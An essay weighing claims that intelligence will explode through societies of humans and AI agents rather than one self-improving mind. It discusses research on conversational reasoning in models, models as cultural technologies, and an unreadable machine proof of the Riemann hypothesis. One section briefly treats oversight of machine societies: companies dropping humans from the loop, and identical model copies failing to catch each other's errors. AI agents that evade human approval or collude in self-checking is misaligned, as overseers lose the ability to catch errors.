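If a machine thought of a new theory in physics and a thousand people built the experiment that confirmed it, nobody could say which of them had made the discovery. Some writers think that intelligence has always grown through groups like this. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, do expect an explosion, but they think the conventional picture, in which one enormous mind improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. They expect billions of people and far more AI systems to become more intelligent together, much as a city grows. (James Evans is the Chicago professor who studied how scientists cite each other. All three also belong to a research team at Google.)

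### New units of thought

Evans and colleagues claim that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as they lived in larger groups. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without each one having to rediscover it, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of the thinking into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. Large language models come next in the series, because developers train them on the written record of all this.

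Chiang made a similar point about civilisation improving itself, and the list looks much like Benzon's ranks. But Benzon and Hays hold that a culture reaches a new rank only when a substantial fraction of its people can think in the new way, while Evans and colleagues hold that a group can become more intelligent even if none of its members do.

The history supports them less well than they suppose. On primates they cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Even if social life drove that change, it produced better hardware in each head. (The cause is also in dispute. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.)

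The later steps fit much better, because human brains have hardly changed since people began to write. But this is also a reason for caution, since brains could not improve quickly over the past 5,000 years and any rapid gain had to come from institutions. With AI, developers can change both the design of a single system and the way many systems work together, and the history of writing and law can't show which will matter more.

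### The scribe and the grain store

The essay's best example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps the accounts of a grain store. Suppose he records that 300 baskets of barley came in, 60 went out as rations, and 240 remain. Twenty other scribes do the same elsewhere. Anyone who adds up their tablets can tell whether the city has enough to feed its workers until the harvest, and can send barley from a full store to an empty one. The scribe doesn't need to know any of this to do his part, as long as he counts and writes correctly. Evans and colleagues say that he did not comprehend the system's economic function, and that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

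The system did something that no scribe could do alone. Whether that made it more intelligent depends on what it had to be good at. It could keep a city fed, but it could not settle a quarrel or learn a song, so it fell far short of Good's definition. "Functionally" presumably limits the claim to the job the system was for. Being better than a person at one job, as a fishing net is at catching fish, does not amount to an intelligence explosion.

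It is also unclear how much people understood. Evans and colleagues offer no evidence about what scribes knew. Yearly summary accounts survive from Mesopotamian cities of around 2000 BC, so some officials looked at the totals, though they probably had no general idea of an economy. The example therefore shows that a group can act on information that no member has put together. It is much weaker evidence that a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

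### An argument inside one model

For evidence about AI, Evans and colleagues rely on a study that two of them co-wrote. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the long working notes that reasoning models produce before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same or similar starting points. Another AI model then marked where the notes read like a conversation: a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, a disagreement, or a reconciliation.

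The reasoning models' notes contained far more back-and-forth. On the same problems, and allowing for the length of the notes, questions followed by answers were 34.5 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's notes than in those of its ordinary counterpart. For QwQ-32B, the difference was 45.9 points. The marking model also sorted the notes into distinct voices, such as a careful checker and a source of wild ideas. To test how reliably it did this, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned words to the right person 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four.

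A correlation like this doesn't show that the arguing helps, so Kim and colleagues also ran experiments. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They made this pattern stronger or weaker while the model worked on number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 using arithmetic. In a separate experiment, they trained two even smaller models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded the models for right answers.

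| Model | What Kim and colleagues did | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Left it alone | 27.1% |
| | Strengthened the surprise pattern | 54.8% |
| | Weakened the surprise pattern | 23.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after 40 steps of training | Started it on dialogues | about 38% |
| | Started it on monologues | about 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after 150 steps of training | Started it on dialogues | about 40% |
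| | Started it on monologues | about 18% |

A Qwen model that started with neither kind of example, and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format, also began to write questions to itself and objections to its own reasoning as it improved. It eventually caught up with the model that had started with dialogues.

Evans and colleagues go too far in concluding that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. Their interventions were on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly doing arithmetic puzzles, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Weakening the surprise pattern made the small model less conversational but lowered its score by only 3.3 points, so it solved most of its puzzles without much help from conversation. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Checking helps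 a solitary thinker too, and an "Oh!" may simply be a good prompt for it. Kim and colleagues estimate that a little over a fifth of the gain came through checking and three similar habits, but the rest could have come through anything they did not measure.

The study shows at most that one model reasons better when it imitates several people, and nothing follows from that about how Sumerian cities or primate troops became more capable. The result may even support the conventional picture, because if a single model can argue usefully with itself, a single machine can have some of the benefits of a society without being one. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the notes record a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. Evans and colleagues' argument depends on that difference, because they contrast a society with a single mind.

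### Models as libraries and markets

A year earlier Evans had written a more sceptical article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They argue that large models, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, are a way for people to use what other people know, and are not intelligent agents or agents in the making.

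Markets and language models both compress information from many people. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, and people on the other side of the world drink less coffee without having heard of the frost. The price reduces a huge amount of information to one number and discards most of it. A language model compresses what millions of people have written and also loses some of it, but a user can rearrange the rest. According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

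On this view, the Singularity is mostly a distraction. Farrell writes that the approach "pushes Singularity thinking to one side", in a passage quoted in Benzon's blog post *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). Farrell and Shalizi have since written in *AI as Social Technology* that AI is best understood as another stage in a long industrial revolution. This would still be a large change. Farrell and colleagues point out that print and bureaucracy transformed societies, and that calling models a cultural technology implies that their likely effects are, if anything, bigger.

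Farrell and colleagues were right that models owe most of what they know to people who wrote things down, but their claims about the limits of models have held up less well. They wrote that models are no more like agents than library catalogues are, that greater scale would not change this, and that models tend to be least accurate in new situations. By late 2026, companies were using models as agents that could finish a day's programming, and models had proved theorems that nobody had written down. The comparison with library catalogues and markets also fails because language models help to build their successors, which is where the argument for an intelligence explosion begins.

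Evans's two articles are hard to reconcile. The first denies that large models are agents, while the second predicts that trillions of AI agents will think alongside people. He could say that the model is the cultural technology and that developers build agents with it. That seems reasonable, but then the first article gives no reason to disregard superintelligent agents, since somebody might build one with a very good model.

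### The global brain

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued for a distributed singularity long before language models existed. He expected superhuman intelligence to belong to the whole network of people and machines, which he called the global brain, rather than to one AI system. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) summarises the idea as better communication gradually turning humanity into something like a brain, with individuals in the place of neurons. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen connects the global brain with stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without any need to plan together. An ant that finds food leaves a scent that others follow, and a stranger can finish an encyclopedia article that someone else left half-written online.

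This gives a mechanism for collective thought, which the grain accounts lacked. It also makes the Singularity gradual. *A World of Views* (2014) redefines it as a historical process in which people and their tools increasingly depend on each other. But if the word covers that whole process, the Singularity began with stone tools, and it is hard to say what would count as its failing to happen. Heylighen's version also assumes that people will remain useful neurons, but in an online encyclopedia the same model can leave an article half-finished and later complete it.

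### A society with no people in it

Evans and colleagues describe AI agents that already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. A copy that meets a difficult subproblem can start a small group, which disbands once it has the answer. None of this requires a person, so a society made only of machines could design better machines to join it. Growing through groups would then be one way for an intelligence explosion to happen.

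The arguments for an intelligence explosion already allowed for knowledge held by groups. Solomonoff's growing population of artificial researchers and the workforce in the model based on returns to research are both societies of machines.

Evans and colleagues insist that "humans remain in the loop" for a political reason. Like the framers of the American constitution, they think no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that companies will. Any work left to people would hold up the rest, so a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to do without them.

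A better reason to doubt a runaway of this sort is that copies think alike. Suppose eleven reviewers each judge a proposed improvement correctly 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. If all eleven are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, no better than a single reviewer. Human groups already have some of this independence because people have led different lives. Developers can give copies of a model different personalities, as Kim and colleagues found reasoning models doing by themselves, but different personalities don't guarantee different mistakes. The problem is smaller where something outside the group can catch errors. For example, a thousand identical mathematicians with a proof checker won't accept a false theorem, though they may all overlook the same idea.

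The same calculation applies to what Evans and colleagues recommend. Developers now correct a model mostly by having people rate its answers, which won't work for billions of agents. The researchers would rather design institutions, like a court in which the roles of judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them, and have AI systems with different values check each other. For example, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring program. The audit would work much better if the two systems did not come from the same model.

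They also complain that fear of a single giant mind leads to policies against something people may never build. This criticism is fair for some policies, but a rule requiring human approval for automated AI research would apply to a thousand cooperating systems as easily as to one.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

Even if people stay in the group, its knowledge might grow without any person understanding more. Everyone could end up in the scribe's position. Suppose machines prove a thousand new theorems a year, and independent programs verify every proof, but no human can follow any of them, even with help. Has human knowledge grown?

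The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came close to this in November 2026. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with no paper to explain it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at twenty pages a day. Alpöge first said 250,000 pages but later admitted that this was a joke. He also bet that most of the proof was unnecessary.

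Nobody had to read the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to establish that it was right. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, describes how they certified it in about a day. They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and nothing weaker. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs then checked every step. Two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory. The communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof. Mathematicians may well succeed, which would mean the proof just hasn't been read yet, whereas in the thought experiment nobody ever succeeds.

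Most of us already believe a great deal on other people's word. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He had struggled with first-year calculus, could not read the articles that support the theory, and thought he might never be able to. He argues that his belief is still rational if he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for it. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because nobody can check more than a little of what a complex culture knows.

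But Hardwig adds that a chain of people who trust each other must end with somebody who has the evidence, since trust alone doesn't establish anything. For example, a reader might believe a journalist, who believes a mathematician who has read the proof. In the thought experiment, no mathematician has read the proof, so the chain doesn't meet this condition.

There are two ways to save the chain. It could end with the people who ran the checking programs. They can follow the whole argument that these programs accept only valid proofs and accepted this one, so the theorem is true. This is good evidence that the proof works, probably better than most human referees can offer for a long paper, but it contains none of the proof's own reasons. Alternatively, the chain could end with the machine, which would then have to count as a member of the group that knows.

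Hardwig faced a similar choice over research that no individual could carry out, such as a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. He could say either that the team knows the result and no member does, or that each member knows it partly by trusting the others. In the physics experiment, however, every piece of the evidence was known to at least one person.

So people would know more truths, and on good grounds, but that would not necessarily mean mathematics had advanced. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer Thurston (1993) denies that mathematicians work to a "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thinks they succeed by helping people to understand mathematics and think more clearly about it. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston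 thought they accepted the result but wanted to understand why it was true, which they could not learn from a long computation. He compares them to people who print out the first 10,000 primes on their first computer and then discover that they didn't really want the list.

Thurston also explains what a formal proof leaves out. He lists several ways to think of the derivative of a function: the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation, or what the curve looks like under a strong microscope. He remembers learning each as a separate idea, but the differences start to disappear once someone defines them precisely, because the definitions are all equivalent. Seventeen million lines of Lean consist entirely of such definitions and deductions, so they leave out any pictures that might have helped a person.

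By Thurston's standard, the thousand theorems a year would be worth very little, though I think they would be worth something. Someone who learns that a conjecture is true can stop looking for a counterexample, and can use it to prove other things in ways that people do understand. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, notes that philosophers of mathematics have mostly asked what justifies a claim to knowledge, although we ultimately want understanding from mathematics. The thought experiment separates justification from understanding almost completely. Human proofs rarely did, because the person who had the justification usually had at least some of the understanding.

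The strong form of the experiment, in which explanation is impossible, may never occur. Machines can write explanations too, and mathematicians turned the AI proof about primitive sets into a method they now use. More likely, there will be too much to explain. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proofs may arrive faster than people can review them.

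### Who will do the understanding

Understanding doesn't keep in a library as well as theorems do. Thurston describes how a group of mathematicians who talk to each other can keep ideas alive for years that their papers hardly record. When they stop, later readers have only the formal version. Suppose that mathematicians come to understand 50 of the machines' theorems each year, and that 2 percent of the theorems they have understood lapse each year as people retire or forget. If *U* is the number that somebody currently understands, then

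*dU/dt* = 50 − 0.02*U*

The number of theorems people understand, *U*, stops growing at 2,500 because people can only learn and remember so much, while the number the machines have proved keeps growing without limit. After fifty years the machines have proved 50,000 theorems and people understand about 1,600 of them. Better explanations would raise the maximum of 2,500. If half the mathematicians left, and those who stayed learned at the same rate as before, it would fall to 1,250.

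Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions and published the results in October 2026. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9 percent said they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a few months earlier, and 76.3 percent thought AI would make a permanent job harder to get. About 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 percent had decided to.

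People volunteered for the survey, so those who were most worried may have been keenest to answer, and by its own account it does not represent the whole field. The main question, quoted in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), was only whether the probability of staying had gone up or down. A drop from 60 to 55 percent therefore counts the same as a drop from 90 to 10, so the survey can't show how many people will leave. It also came out three weeks before the Riemann proof, and opinions may have changed since.

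The answers about motivation bear more directly on understanding. Romero reports that 77 percent felt less motivated to do research and 10 percent felt more motivated. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would give the problem to an AI. One described a visitor who heard about a problem and came back with a machine's proof. If Thurston is right that mathematicians pass on their ways of thinking mostly by talking to each other, this secrecy could do lasting damage even if nobody leaves.

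Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, think mathematicians should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on explaining them. They want universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations than by papers alone. This work would need funding. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, observes that if truth were the only purpose of mathematics, a society should divide its money among people, computers and planks of wood according to how much truth each produces. He rejects that purpose because he thinks mathematics is by definition something people do. His definition won't persuade a government that only wants theorems, but a government that wants people to be able to use and question them has a reason to keep training mathematicians.
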